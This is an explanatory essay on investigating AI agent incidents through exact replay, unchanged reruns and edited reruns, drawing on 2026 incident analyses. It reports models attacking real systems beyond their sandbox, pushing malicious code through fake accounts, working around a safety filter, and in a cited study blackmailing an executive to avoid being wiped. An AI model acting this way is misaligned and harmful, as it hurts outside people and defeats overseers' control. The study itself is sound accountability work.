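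By November 2026 the slowdown from deterministic serving had shrunk much further. Xin and colleagues observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that much of the variation arises because the serving software switches between kernels as the load changes. They fixed the choice of kernel in advance for each type of workload. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal serving, whereas the built-in deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. On a model with 70 billion parameters spread over four GPUs, all 512 randomly sampled outputs replayed bit for bit in different batches.

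An inference system's "deterministic" mode may still not reproduce every result exactly. Qin and colleagues define a system as deterministic if, on a fixed model and deployment, the same prompt and sampler state always give bit-identical logits, however the server schedules the work. They tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang against this definition. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations passed every test, but on Gemma 3 4B, all four failed some tests of every kind. They then built their own system, Vosti, and used computer-checked proofs to show that it meets the definition, under stated assumptions about the compiler and the hardware. Vosti runs on only one GPU and is slower than normal serving.

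At least one major developer has built determinism into its systems. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report on its model, describes batch-invariant and deterministic kernels for both training and inference, with "minimal performance overhead". This should help DeepSeek repeat its calculations, but it doesn't guarantee that customers can get a past answer reproduced. Anyone who hosts an open-weight model can turn on the deterministic modes in vLLM or SGLang. In January 2026, Gond and colleagues wrote that deterministic inference was still largely confined to debugging and verification.

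A deterministic mode helps an investigation only if the operator had it switched on before the incident. Cankaya proposes keeping better records instead. Ordinary serving software gives identical results when the hardware, software, weights and batch sizes are all the same, so a server can run at full speed and log just one whole number per step, the batch size. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips. It reproduced every bit of the intermediate results checked in a small model. The approach fails for the few kernels whose order of addition depends on which processor finishes first. Among the models tested, only Kimi-K2-Thinking gave different results on repeated runs for this reason.

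### Changing one input and keeping the draws

If the draws are available, an investigator can ask what this run would have done with a different input. The usual method is the Gumbel-max construction, which Michael Oberst and David Sontag applied to counterfactuals in 2019. For each possible token, the software draws a random number g from the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided. It adds g to the natural logarithm of the token's probability p and chooses the token with the highest total. This procedure chooses each token with exactly its probability p.

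*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024), by Chatzi and colleagues, applies this to language models. One keeps every g, edits the context, has the model compute new probabilities, and sees which token is now selected.

Suppose an agent's next word can only be "publish", "ask" or "stop". In the incident it had probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 for these words, and it wrote "publish". The investigator deletes a sentence from the instructions, and the probabilities become 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1.

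| Word | Draw g | Original p | Original ln p + g | Edited p | Edited ln p + g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| publish | 0.50 | 0.5 | **−0.19** | 0.4 | −0.42 |
| ask | 0.80 | 0.1 | −1.50 | 0.5 | **0.11** |
| stop | −0.10 | 0.4 | −1.02 | 0.1 | −2.40 |

With these draws, the model picks "publish" in the original context and "ask" in the edited one, so the sentence made the difference. If the draw for "publish" had been 1.50, its totals would have been 0.81 and 0.58. The model would then have picked "publish" in both contexts, and the sentence would have made no difference to this run.

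If nobody recorded the draws, the investigator has to infer them from the output. In principle, the investigator could generate many sets of draws and keep only those that lead to the observed text. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024), by Ravfogel and colleagues, presents an algorithm for inferring the draws, called hindsight Gumbel sampling. Many sets of draws could have produced the same output, so the result is a probability. In the example, about 66% of the sets that originally produce "publish" still produce it after the edit, so the probability of necessity for this one word is about 0.34.

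That figure depends on the Gumbel-max construction, and other ways of drawing the word are equally valid. A simpler method divides the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per word, each with a length equal to the word's probability, and picks the word whose segment contains a random point. With the segments in the order publish, ask, stop, "publish" covers 0 to 0.5 before the edit and 0 to 0.4 after it. Four fifths of the points that gave "publish" still do, so the probability of necessity is 0.2. With the order ask, publish, stop, "publish" covers 0.1 to 0.6 before the edit and 0.5 to 0.9 after it. Only a fifth of the points that gave "publish" still do, so the probability of necessity is 0.8.

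All three methods produce the words with exactly the same probabilities before and after the edit, so an investigator could not tell them apart with any number of ordinary reruns. All three answers also lie within the Tian-Pearl bounds, which here run from 0.2 to 1. Keeping the draws gives a more definite answer only because the investigator adds an assumption about how the draws work.

An argument for Gumbel-max is that it has a property called counterfactual stability, which means that the chosen word stays the same unless the edit makes some other word more likely relative to it. Without this property, a replay could lead to the strange conclusion that making an act more likely would have prevented it. In the two-token example from Chatzi and colleagues, the model picks "A" when "A" has a probability of 0.6 and "B" has 0.4. If the edit raises the probability of "A" to 0.7, the counterfactual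 must also be "A".

The same property makes the method favour the token that the model actually produced, and *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) observes that the method always raises that token's probability. In the example, "publish" has a 40% chance in a fresh rerun of the edited context but a 66% chance in the Gumbel-max counterfactual. A party that wants to show its instruction made no difference would therefore prefer Gumbel-max to the segment method with "ask" first.

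One could instead use the same method as the server's code. This gives a factual answer about what that program would have output with those random numbers. But the answer may depend on the order in which a programmer listed the tokens, which has nothing to do with how dangerous the model or the instruction was. Two companies serving the same model with the same probabilities could get opposite results for the same incident.

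Reusing the original random draws also means less as an agent run goes on, because each draw is tied to a position in the text. If the edited run inserts one extra word, the draw that originally determined whether to run a command may now determine where to put a comma. Reusing the draws is most informative up to the first changed token, and a few hundred tokens later it may be little better than using fresh ones.

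### The records that a replay needs

An exact replay requires consistent records from several parties. Cankaya lists the hardware type, weights, software versions, batch sizes and how the model was divided among chips. Replaying an agent incident also requires complete records of the sampling and the tools.

| Record | Why the replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Weights, in the number format actually deployed | Retraining or compressing the model changes its policy |
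| Full context, including standing instructions, templates, hidden reasoning and compaction summaries | A missing passage, or even a new date, changes the input |
| Temperature and other sampling settings | They change the probabilities of the tokens |
| Seeds, or the random numbers themselves, and the sampling code | They determine which token wins |
| Chip type, software versions and division of the model among chips | They affect rounding |
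| Batch size at each step, unless the kernels are batch-invariant | It changes the order of additions |
| Tool results, with their order and times | They are part of the context for later actions |
| State of the outside world | A changed run may make requests that the original never made |

An investigator can repeat an unchanged run without access to the outside world by feeding the saved tool results back to the model. If an edited run issues a new command, there is no saved result to return, so the investigator needs a snapshot of the environment. For Mythos 5's attack, the snapshot would need to include the PyPI registry and the vendors' scanners as they were that day. Reruns that sample new outputs don't need the original seeds or batch sizes.

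Replay can become impossible even if nobody tries to prevent it. When a developer retires a model, customers lose access to it, and if the developer also deletes the weights, nobody can run it again. An unannounced update is harder to notice than a retirement, because the model's name stays the same while the weights, the standing instructions or the serving software change. Even a routine software update can alter a model's internal values. Cankaya compared two versions of Nvidia's software and found differences of 1% to 5% in these values.

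An outside investigator may also lack the model's reasoning. If a provider gives its customers only a summary of the reasoning, or none at all, the operator's transcript has gaps where the model made its decisions. A fresh copy has to write new reasoning to fill them, and it may reach a different decision. The developer could fill the gaps from its own logs, but companies routinely delete logs to save space or protect privacy. Random seeds and batch sizes are useful to almost nobody until something goes wrong, so companies have little reason to keep them unless the law requires it.

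### When supposedly identical copies differ

A serving fault can also make copies of one model behave differently. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports on Anthropic's postmortem of three separate bugs that intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers during August and early September 2025. Anthropic was serving the models on three hardware platforms, and the problem at first looked like normal variation.

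According to the status notice that Willison (2025) quotes, one bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and became worse from 29 August. A second bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), adds that the second bug also affected Claude Opus 3. Because each bug affected only some requests, two customers could send the same request to "Claude Sonnet 4" on the same day, and only one of them would get a properly working copy.

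According to the postmortem, Anthropic never lowers the quality of its models because of demand or server load. This is consistent with the finding that load changes the text, because different rounding can change the words without making the answers worse on average.

Suppose that a tenth of requests go to faulty servers, where copies commit some harmful act 50% of the time, and that copies on healthy servers commit it 1% of the time. An investigator who sends reruns through the ordinary service will measure a recurrence rate of 5.9%, with 85% of the harmful acts coming from the faulty servers. If the investigator sees only the overall rate, they may mistake the effect of the bug for a mild tendency of the model to do harm. Once engineers fix the bug, the measured rate will fall to 1%.

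Exact replay is good at catching this kind of error. Cankaya suggests that servers store a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of some numbers from late in the calculation. Anyone with the other records can recompute those numbers and compare the fingerprints. A mismatch means the weights, the chip or the software differed from those recorded.

A match is less conclusive, because a system can be deterministic and wrong. Qin and colleagues give the extreme example of a program that always outputs zeros. If the investigator replays the incident on the same faulty software, the fault will recur and the fingerprints will match. Ruling out a serving fault therefore requires a second implementation that somebody has checked separately. Its results may differ slightly from the original's because of rounding alone.

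## Rerunning the unchanged transcript

Investigators who cannot replay a run exactly can still find out whether its outcome was typical. They cut the transcript before the harmful act, run many copies of the model from there with the context unchanged, and measure how often the act recurs.

If the copies repeat the act at a high rate, the model has a standing disposition to act this way in that context, while a low rate suggests that the original run was a rare outcome. A high rate does not clear the operator, who usually wrote much of the context, and other models might have attacked in it too. A low rate does not clear the developer, because an act that a model commits once in 1,000 runs will occur about ten times in 10,000. It does not clear the operator either, since safeguards exist partly to catch rare acts.

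Investigators should expect some low repeat rates, because they pick out runs that ended in harm, and some of those runs were unlucky. Even if none of 100 copies repeats the act, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

### Typical errors and an untypical retreat

Two of the misjudgements in the 2026 incidents were typical of the models that made them, so bad luck explains little of either. Anthropic's internal research model deliberated for about 50,000 tokens before wrongly concluding that the internet was simulated. When Anthropic reran this deliberation, copies reached the same conclusion 75% of the time. Opus 4.7's failure to consider whether it was allowed to attack a real company was even more typical. In reruns of key moments from its transcript, it questioned the site's ownership or its own authorization in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time.

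By contrast, the research model's best decision, to stop once it recognised a real company's name, was unusual. When Anthropic started copies from that point, action 1,238, and let each take up to ten actions, only 5.5% backed off. Anyone who judged the model by its transcript alone would have overestimated its restraint.

A copy that carried on for ten actions might still have stopped later. Anthropic notes that this depends on whether the model's successive decisions are independent, and does not know whether they are. Suppose every stretch of ten actions brings a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping. The chance of carrying on through n stretches is then 0.945ⁿ, so the chance of stopping within twenty stretches, or 200 actions, is

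1 − 0.945²⁰ ≈ 0.68.

Half the copies would stop within about 120 actions.

At the other extreme, something in a copy's first few sentences after the cut might determine whether it ever stops. Then 5.5% of copies stop almost immediately, the rest never do, and the share that has stopped after 200 actions is still 5.5%. The real pattern could also be between these extremes. If half the copies have an 11% chance of stopping in every stretch and the other half have no chance, about 45% of all copies stop within 200 actions, and the share never exceeds 50%.

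In all three cases, 5.5% of copies stop within the first ten actions, so only longer reruns can tell the cases apart. They differ in the share of remaining copies that stop in each later stretch of ten actions. That share stays at 5.5% if the decisions are independent and drops to zero if the first few sentences settle the outcome. In the mixed case it falls slowly, to 5.2% in the second stretch and about 1% in the twentieth, so the investigator would need many copies as well as long runs.

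In the original run, the research model began breaking into neighbouring systems at about action 772, so it went roughly 466 actions without backing off. If it had a steady, independent 5.5% chance of backing off in every ten actions, it had only a 7% chance of continuing that long. One run is weak evidence, but it suggests that the chance of stopping was lower before the company's name appeared. Edited reruns with an invented company name also suggest this.

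### How the rate depends on the definition and the cut

Anthropic also reran the transcripts from points where the models were about to do harm. The table gives the share of copies of the original model that went ahead with the harmful action. The sandbox is the closed environment that was supposed to contain the exercise.

| Model and cut point | Length of rerun | What counted | Share of copies |
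|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, action 58 | Five turns | Acting outside the sandbox | 74–89% |
| Mythos 5, action 67 | Five turns | Acting outside the sandbox | About 45% |
| Mythos 5, action 67 | One turn | Going ahead | About 77% |
| Research model, action 764 | One turn | Going ahead | Nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.7, action 1,816 | One turn | Going ahead | About 83% |

The five-turn figures cover both unedited contexts and edited ones, which did not differ significantly.

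At action 67, Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing a malicious package. The recurrence rate from that point was about 77% within one turn but about 45% within five. A copy that goes ahead in its first turn has also gone ahead within five, so the five-turn rate should have been at least as high as the one-turn rate if the graders in both experiments had counted the same act. They were probably counting different things. The graders were language models, and Anthropic advises more caution about absolute rates from a single grader than about comparisons between conditions.

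The five-turn rate is also lower at action 67 than at action 58, although the model was closer to the attack by then. At action 58 it was still exploring what it could reach and had not yet done anything harmful. Perhaps much of the behavior counted as acting outside the sandbox at that point was further exploration, which copies do readily.

The results for Opus 4.7 show even more plainly how much the definition of the act matters. In a separate experiment, 69% of its unedited reruns acted on the real company's site: 48% only read pages or user data, while 21% changed something, tried to get round a login or scanned the system. The recurrence rate is therefore 69% if the act is "using the site without permission" and 21% if it is "attacking the site". The published percentages are all multiples of 1/48, which suggests that Anthropic ran 48 copies per condition. With that sample size, the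 95% confidence interval around 69% runs from about 55% to 80%.

Even with one fixed definition, the rate depends on where the transcript is cut. Let R(t) be the probability that the act eventually happens, given the first t actions of the transcript. R(t) is the average of R(t + 1) over everything that could happen at the next action, so some continuations raise it and others lower it. In a run that ended in the act, it must have climbed overall from R(0) to 1.

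Suppose 4% of copies adopt a certain plan, three quarters of those carry it out, and no other copy does harm. The recurrence rate is then 3% when copies are rerun from the start of the task and 75% when they are rerun from just after the plan. Both figures are correct, but a developer who wanted to present the attack as a freak event would rerun from the start, while an accuser who wanted to show a settled habit would rerun from after the plan.

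Cutting the transcript late also leaves the model's earlier misconduct in the context, and copies may continue it. In reruns from points near Mythos 5's harmful actions, none of the unedited copies stopped. Those copies started from a transcript in which the model had apparently been attacking for some time, so the result is poor evidence of how readily Mythos 5 would start an attack. Cutting earlier removes the misconduct, but the copies then need more invented tool results to reach the same point.

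### Finding the step where the outcome changed

If R(t) jumps between two neighbouring cuts, the action between them made the outcome much more likely. An investigator could look for jumps by running 100 copies from each of the 1,881 actions in Mythos 5's transcript, but that would take about 188,000 reruns. Repeated halving, as in the search of the Pong run, would take about 11 cuts and 1,100 reruns. After each cut, the investigator keeps the half in which R(t) rises from below 50% to above it. This would find one such crossing, though there might be others.

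Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied the exhaustive version to single sentences of reasoning. They took ten mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and collected one right and one wrong solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it. From the second group, they used only those in which the model replaced the sentence with something different in meaning. They measured the sentence's importance by how much the two sets of final answers differed, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions.

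Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered most. A cruder method, which stops the model after each sentence and has it answer immediately, had pointed to the calculations instead. Calculations change the answer the model would give when interrupted, but an earlier plan has often determined which calculations it will do. For an incident, this suggests looking for the decisive step where the model chose its plan, which may come long before the harmful command.

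Deleting a sentence may have little effect if the model soon writes the same thing again. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the text, and called the number of attempts the sentence's resilience. They then measured the sentence's effect using only continuations in which the idea never returned.

The researchers tested a scenario in which a fictional company's AI assistant learns from emails that it is about to be wiped and that the executive responsible is having an affair. They collected 20 runs ending in blackmail from each of four models and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Sentences about self-preservation, such as a declaration that the model's survival came first, took about one to four attempts to remove, and removing them hardly changed how often the models resorted to blackmail. Sentences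 about planning the blackmail had a larger effect. Someone reading a single transcript could easily have mistaken the declared motive for the cause. The researchers call the self-preservation finding a null result from one scenario, and it does not rule out a motive that the models never wrote down.

Some outcomes may have no decisive step. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and picked out reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They put longer and longer portions of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint. Across 40 questions, the share of copies giving the wrong answer usually rose gradually instead of jumping at one sentence. An investigator who named a single step as decisive in such a case would be choosing somewhat arbitrarily.

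*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) extends resampling to whole agent actions and points out that this can make an irrelevant early step look as important as the step that caused the failure. For example, if only the second step of a three-step run matters, and it goes wrong half the time, redrawing the first step rescues half the runs because the second step is then redrawn too. Redrawing the second step also rescues half, so the two steps look equally important. Redrawing the third step rescues none.

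Shah blames the latest step at which redrawing still makes a statistically clear difference, which here is the second. This rule found the right step in a small artificial model where Shah knew the answer in advance. But the result depends on the number of reruns. With enough of them, even a 1% chance of rescue becomes statistically clear, and the blame moves to a later step. Shah also leaves out real tools with side effects, which incidents involve.

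### Asking a language model to name the step

Rerunning every step takes a lot of compute, so many researchers have instead tried giving the whole log to a language model and asking it where the run went wrong. The usual test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents that gave wrong answers. Human annotators marked the decisive error in each run, defined as the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned failure into success. This definition compares the agent with an ideal agent, whereas an unchanged rerun compares it with other copies of itself. A step can therefore be a decisive error even if the model would make the same mistake every time.

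In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several models on the benchmark without giving them the correct answers to the tasks. They also trained a small model, AgenTracer-8B, to find errors.

| Model | Right step, hand-built systems | Right step, automatically built systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19% | 39% |
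| AgenTracer-8B | 21% | 37% |

The models were much better at naming the responsible agent, with accuracies of 38% to 65%. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that this task is easier because one agent may act many times in a run, so a judge can pick the wrong step but still name the right agent.

The standard methods have not become reliable on this benchmark since those 2025 models were tested. *DeFA* (2026) reports results for a method that reads the log one step at a time. With three different models, it identified the exact step in 22% to 27% of the Who&When runs and came within three steps in about 60%. An investigator could use such a method to choose where to start the reruns, but it is not accurate enough to determine who was at fault.

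Part of the problem lies with the benchmark. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the benchmark's cases and considered the official answer uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own error. In five, two agents had both made mistakes, for example when one gave an impossible instruction and the other did something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the marked step. GPT-5's answer matched the official one in 53% of the certain cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones.

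The wording of the question also matters. Ma and colleagues raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the hand-built systems from 6% to 24% by numbering the steps and adding a reminder of the annotators' instructions.

In DoVer, a language model divides the log into separate attempts and proposes an error in each. To test each hypothesis, the system changes the plan or an instruction at the point of the proposed error and reruns the agents three times. A hypothesis counts as validated if at least two reruns succeed. On three sets of general tasks, DoVer validated 15% to 35% of the hypotheses and refuted 14% to 24%. Most of the rest, 29% to 67% of the total, were inconclusive, often because the agents did not or could not carry out the new instruction.

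DoVer's validation rule does not compare edited reruns with unchanged ones, so an edit can pass by chance. If the agents would have succeeded on 40% of second tries anyway, a worthless edit would pass 35% of the time. The labels used to train AgenTracer-8B have a similar weakness. A language model corrected each step of a failed run in turn, and the first step whose correction was followed by success was labeled the decisive error. If reruns succeed 10% of the time whatever the correction, there is a 65% chance that one of the first ten steps is blamed by chance. Unchanged reruns from the same points would show how often runs succeed without a correction.

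Newer benchmarks avoid human labels by planting the error. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays a successful run exactly up to some step and then inserts a mistake. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only the mistakes that turn success into failure. It contains 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks, with 18 types of error.

Planted errors can leave accidental clues, however. According to *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in 58.8% of the runs from one text-game agent in *Who&When Pro*. But the planting process had left no recorded reasoning after the error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. A high score on such a benchmark may show only that a system has learned to spot signs of tampering that the log of a real incident wouldn't contain.

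*VERSE* (2026) describes another large test with planted faults, in which only 35.7% of the faults made the run fail. A mistake found in a transcript may therefore not have caused the outcome. In 1,354 runs that did fail, a supervising model identified the kind of fault much more reliably than its location. It had particular trouble with omissions. In all 169 cases where the fault was that the agent finished too early, the supervising model picked the message after the fault. Omissions also matter in real incidents, since Opus 4.7's main failing was that it did not ask a question.

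Judging whether the agent or the task was at fault may be easier than identifying which step went wrong. *Verifying the Verifiers* tests how well language models make the first judgment about failed programming tasks. Human annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.929 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The best automated judge reached 0.833. It could run code and tests in a sandbox instead of only reading the log, although this access did not help every model. Weaker judges erred mostly by blaming defects in the task for the agent's own failures. In an incident investigation, the same bias would shift blame from the model to whoever set up its task.

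## Editing the context and rerunning

Investigators can't tell from unchanged reruns which part of the context matters, so they use edited reruns, which compare copies with one change in their context to copies without it. If the two groups do harm at rates too different to be chance, the edit must have caused the difference.

An investigator can edit the evidence, the instructions or the reasoning. Changing a tool result, such as a web page or a security certificate, tests how the model would have acted if the world had looked different. Changing the instructions tests the effect of a choice by the operator. The investigator can also write the start of the model's next stretch of reasoning and let the copy continue, which researchers call prefilling. Prefilling a belief shows what the model would do if it reasoned from that belief, but not whether it would have reached the belief by itself.

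Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports edits of all these types, made to the transcripts of three incidents.

### The need for a neutral edit

An added sentence gives the model new information, but it also interrupts the run, and the interruption itself may have an effect. Investigators can measure that effect with a neutral edit, which, like a placebo, adds text of the same kind in the same place but with no relevant content.

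Anthropic tested copies of its internal research model at the point where the original run had stopped, varying how the copies' reasoning began. Only 5.5% of unedited copies backed off there. When the reasoning began with a statement that the situation was real, 100% backed off, and when it began with a statement that the internet was simulated, none did. With a neutral opening, 14% did.

The "real" statement should therefore be compared with 14%, which still leaves a difference of 86 percentage points. For a weaker edit, the choice of comparison could change the conclusion. An edit that raised the rate to 14% would seem to have more than doubled the model's restraint, even though a neutral sentence raised it just as much.

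Chance may account for some of the gap between 5.5% and 14%. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance with 50 copies in each condition, but rarely with 200. If the effect is real, one possible reason is that the neutral opening replaced the model's own opening words, which usually led straight to the next step of the attack.

Anthropic also edited the evidence at this point, replacing the real company's name with an invented one or making other identifying details look fake, and no copies backed off. This fits the idea that the name had prompted the retreat, but the rate before the edits was only 5.5%. If the true rate had stayed the same, 50 copies would still have produced no retreats about 6% of the time.

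### Mythos 5: facts and reminders

For Mythos 5, Anthropic edited the transcript at action 58, during the model's early exploration, and at action 67, just before it committed to its plan. Anthropic added either signs that the servers were real, such as genuine-looking certificate details, or signs that they were fake. It then let each copy take five turns.

The edits changed what the model wrote. At action 67, signs that the target was real raised the share of copies writing that it might be real from about 11% to 88%. With signs that it was fake, almost none wrote this. But the share that acted outside the sandbox did not change significantly at either point. One copy wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

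These results count against the explanation that Mythos 5 attacked because it lacked strong enough evidence that the situation was real. If that had been the cause, stronger evidence should have lowered the attack rate.

Anthropic then added a line to the tool output stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not an emulated service or a replica. No copy then uploaded the package by the original route, but 22% looked for a simulated way to upload it. Those copies were avoiding the real registry, but they could still mistake it for a simulated one, as the original copy had.

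The internal research model behaved similarly. When Anthropic reran its deliberation about the internet and supplied only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, no copy tried to attack the targets it had found, but every copy then began searching for other targets that might be simulated. An investigator who counted only attacks on the original targets would score the edit as a complete success.

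In another experiment, Anthropic inserted a user message near Mythos 5's harmful actions to state that only the systems explicitly named in the task were in scope. The effect depended heavily on how recent the message was.

| Model turns since the reminder | Copies that stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw it in the other two incidents as well. The model's own continued activity seems to weaken an instruction within a few turns.

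Anthropic's original prompts did not list the permitted systems, but the experiment does not show that a list there would have had a 90% chance of preventing the attack. A list in the opening prompt would have been dozens of actions old when the model committed to its plan and more than a thousand actions old when it published the package, so it might have had less effect by then. But the copies in this experiment already had a long stretch of misconduct in their context, and a list at the start might have kept the model from beginning. Testing this would require adding the list to the original prompt and rerunning the whole task in a simulated environment.

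Anthropic altered recent turns in Mythos 5's transcript or added to them, but left the operator's most obvious mistake in the opening prompt, which falsely told the model that it had no internet access. These reruns therefore cannot establish whether the model would have attacked without that statement.

### Opus 4.7: missing permission

Opus 4.7 had already written that the company it found was real, so Anthropic did not expect more evidence of this to matter. It tested one piece anyway, a domain registration record showing that the business was years old. It then tested two signs that the model lacked permission: a banner in the output of the company's own system stating that access was not permitted, and a more forceful note in the user's turn. The table gives the share of copies that acted on the company's site.

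| Edit | Only read pages or data | Changed data, tried to bypass a login, or scanned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Business record | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| No-access banner | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Operator's note | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The business record also served as an unplanned control for the banner. Adding the record hardly changed the rate, so the large drop after adding the banner was probably due to the banner's content and not just to the extra text.

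The operator's note has no such control. These runs had gone on for hours without a human message, so the note both prohibited access and showed that someone was paying attention. Either could have stopped the copies. A user message that didn't mention access, such as a request to continue, would have helped separate the two effects.

The small effect of the business record is also less certain than it looks. If Anthropic ran 48 copies per condition, as its percentages suggest, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 21 points to a rise of 17. The fall of 46 points after the banner is much too large to be due to chance.

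### Giving the model a way out

Some edits test safeguards that an operator could have provided. Anthropic changed the internal research model's instructions to offer a command for ending the task if the environment had failed. Anthropic required a valid justification and promised the model that it would not be penalised. In reruns from the point where the model discovered that its target had gone down, every copy abandoned the task within four turns. In reruns from a later point, after the model had deliberated about the internet, 40% of copies did so within ten turns.

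This is some of the best evidence against the operator in Anthropic's reruns, because an operator could easily have included such a command, and at the earlier point it would very probably have prevented the attack. The edit combines a command, permission to use it and a promise of no penalty, so the result does not show which of them mattered. That may not be important for deciding whether the operator omitted a useful safeguard.

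Another safeguard is auto mode, a filter in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code that checks each proposed action and, if it blocks one, sends the model the reason. Anthropic does not use it in security tests because it would block too much of the intended work. In a limited number of reruns that started from a blocked action, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company but kept gathering information. The internal model rarely tried to continue its attack. Mythos 5 often tried to get around the block with similar actions, which the filter also blocked.

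The filter would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's, so the model that responded well to blocks would have received few of them. Anthropic suggests that the internal model's run looked too much like an ordinary exercise, which the filter had instructions to allow. A judgement about the missing safeguard has to account for both how often the filter would block a model and how often that model responds well to a block.

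### AISI's edits to the compaction summary

Järviniemi and colleagues, the AISI investigators, edited the compaction summary instead of the latest turns. They compacted the transcript when Mythos 5 was about to submit malicious code to the open-source project, changed the summary, and had copies resume the task from it. Each run could last up to 50 turns and used invented tool results. A fact added to the summary stands in for something the model had discovered earlier in the run.

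The original summary contained misleading terms, such as "personas" for real people. The AISI team replaced these with neutral words in every condition, including the baseline, and then wrote 16 further edits. Some added statements that the model was on the real internet, that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets, or that the attack would affect real people. Others removed details that Mythos 5, when questioned, had cited as evidence that the maintainer was simulated. The team ran 25 copies at each of nine levels, from no edits to all 16 in steps of two, and chose the edits for each run at random from compatible combinations.

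The attack rate did not fall as the number of edits grew. Even with all 16 edits, all 25 copies continued the attack, so the true rate was probably at least 89%.

The team then added a section to the summary whose heading included the words "DO NOT ATTACK". Three of the 25 copies still attacked. The true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, but even the upper figure is a large drop from near certainty. Besides forbidding attacks, the team wrote in this section that the accounts belonged to real outsiders and told the model to undo its earlier actions against them. The section also came at the end of the summary, whereas the other edits were scattered through it. Its position may have contributed to its effect, as with Anthropic's scope reminder.

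After the AISI team removed the misleading terms from the context, copies attacked just as reliably as in the baseline, so the attack did not depend on those terms from the replay point on. The terms could still have mattered earlier in the original run, when the model was forming its plan.

### Why the two investigations differ

Anthropic's reruns suggest that a plain statement of fact is enough to stop Mythos 5, at least on its original route, but AISI's suggest that it is not. The experiments differed in several ways that could explain the different results.

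| | Anthropic's added line | Järviniemi and colleagues' 16 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of the attack | Before the model committed to its plan | About to submit malicious code |
| Position of the facts | In the latest tool output | Scattered through a long summary |
| Length of rerun | Five turns | Up to 50 turns |
| What counted as an attack | Uploading the package by the original route | Harming the maintainer, trying to, or preparing to |
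| Attack rate | 0% | 100% |

A plausible reason is that the AISI copies took over after the attack had begun, when the model had already created an account and posted bait for the maintainer. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), a news article on the October analyses of the AISI incident, reports that recognising harm early reduced attacks but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

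The summary also contained mixed guidance for the copies. Järviniemi and colleagues had added facts against the attack, but the summary's account of the work still ended with a ranked list of next steps, which included watching the bait and submitting the malicious code. Some edits weakened the list, for example by noting that this route would not lead to the flag. But a copy would still attack if it followed the list, and to stop, it would have to infer from the facts that most of the list no longer applied. Anthropic's copies had no comparable list in the latest turn.

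The definitions also matter, since some of the 22% of Anthropic's copies that looked for a simulated way to upload the package might have counted as preparing an attack under the AISI definition. A copy that holds back for five turns also might not hold back for 50, given how quickly the scope reminder lost its effect.

Finally, the facts were different. A statement that a server is on the public internet leaves little room for argument about the server, but the model could still treat a person on the real internet as an actor in the exercise, and AISI's edits had to overcome that idea too. Investigators could distinguish between these explanations by adding a single blunt statement to the AISI transcript just before the code submission, and AISI-style edits to a summary of the PyPI run at action 67.

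In both investigations, an explicit instruction stopped most copies when it came last (90% in one experiment and 22 of 25 in the other). Instructions given much earlier may be less effective. Some of AISI's original prompts mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits, and according to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 tried to attack that network in 7 of the 10 runs with this error.

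### Blaming the context

Both sets of reruns weaken the defence that the context misled Mythos 5, since the model kept attacking when the context contained better evidence or corrected facts. A developer could still argue that the model would have left the real registry alone had it been certain of the truth. But an agent at work is rarely certain, and a sound model would not need certainty before declining to publish malicious code.

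The case for the context as a cause is stronger for Opus 4.7. Comparing the rates with and without the banner gives a probability of necessity of at least 0.67 for the lack of such a notice. However, the company had no duty to put up a notice for a stray AI agent. The operator was the one with a reason to tell the model what it could attack, and the operator's prompt did not do so.

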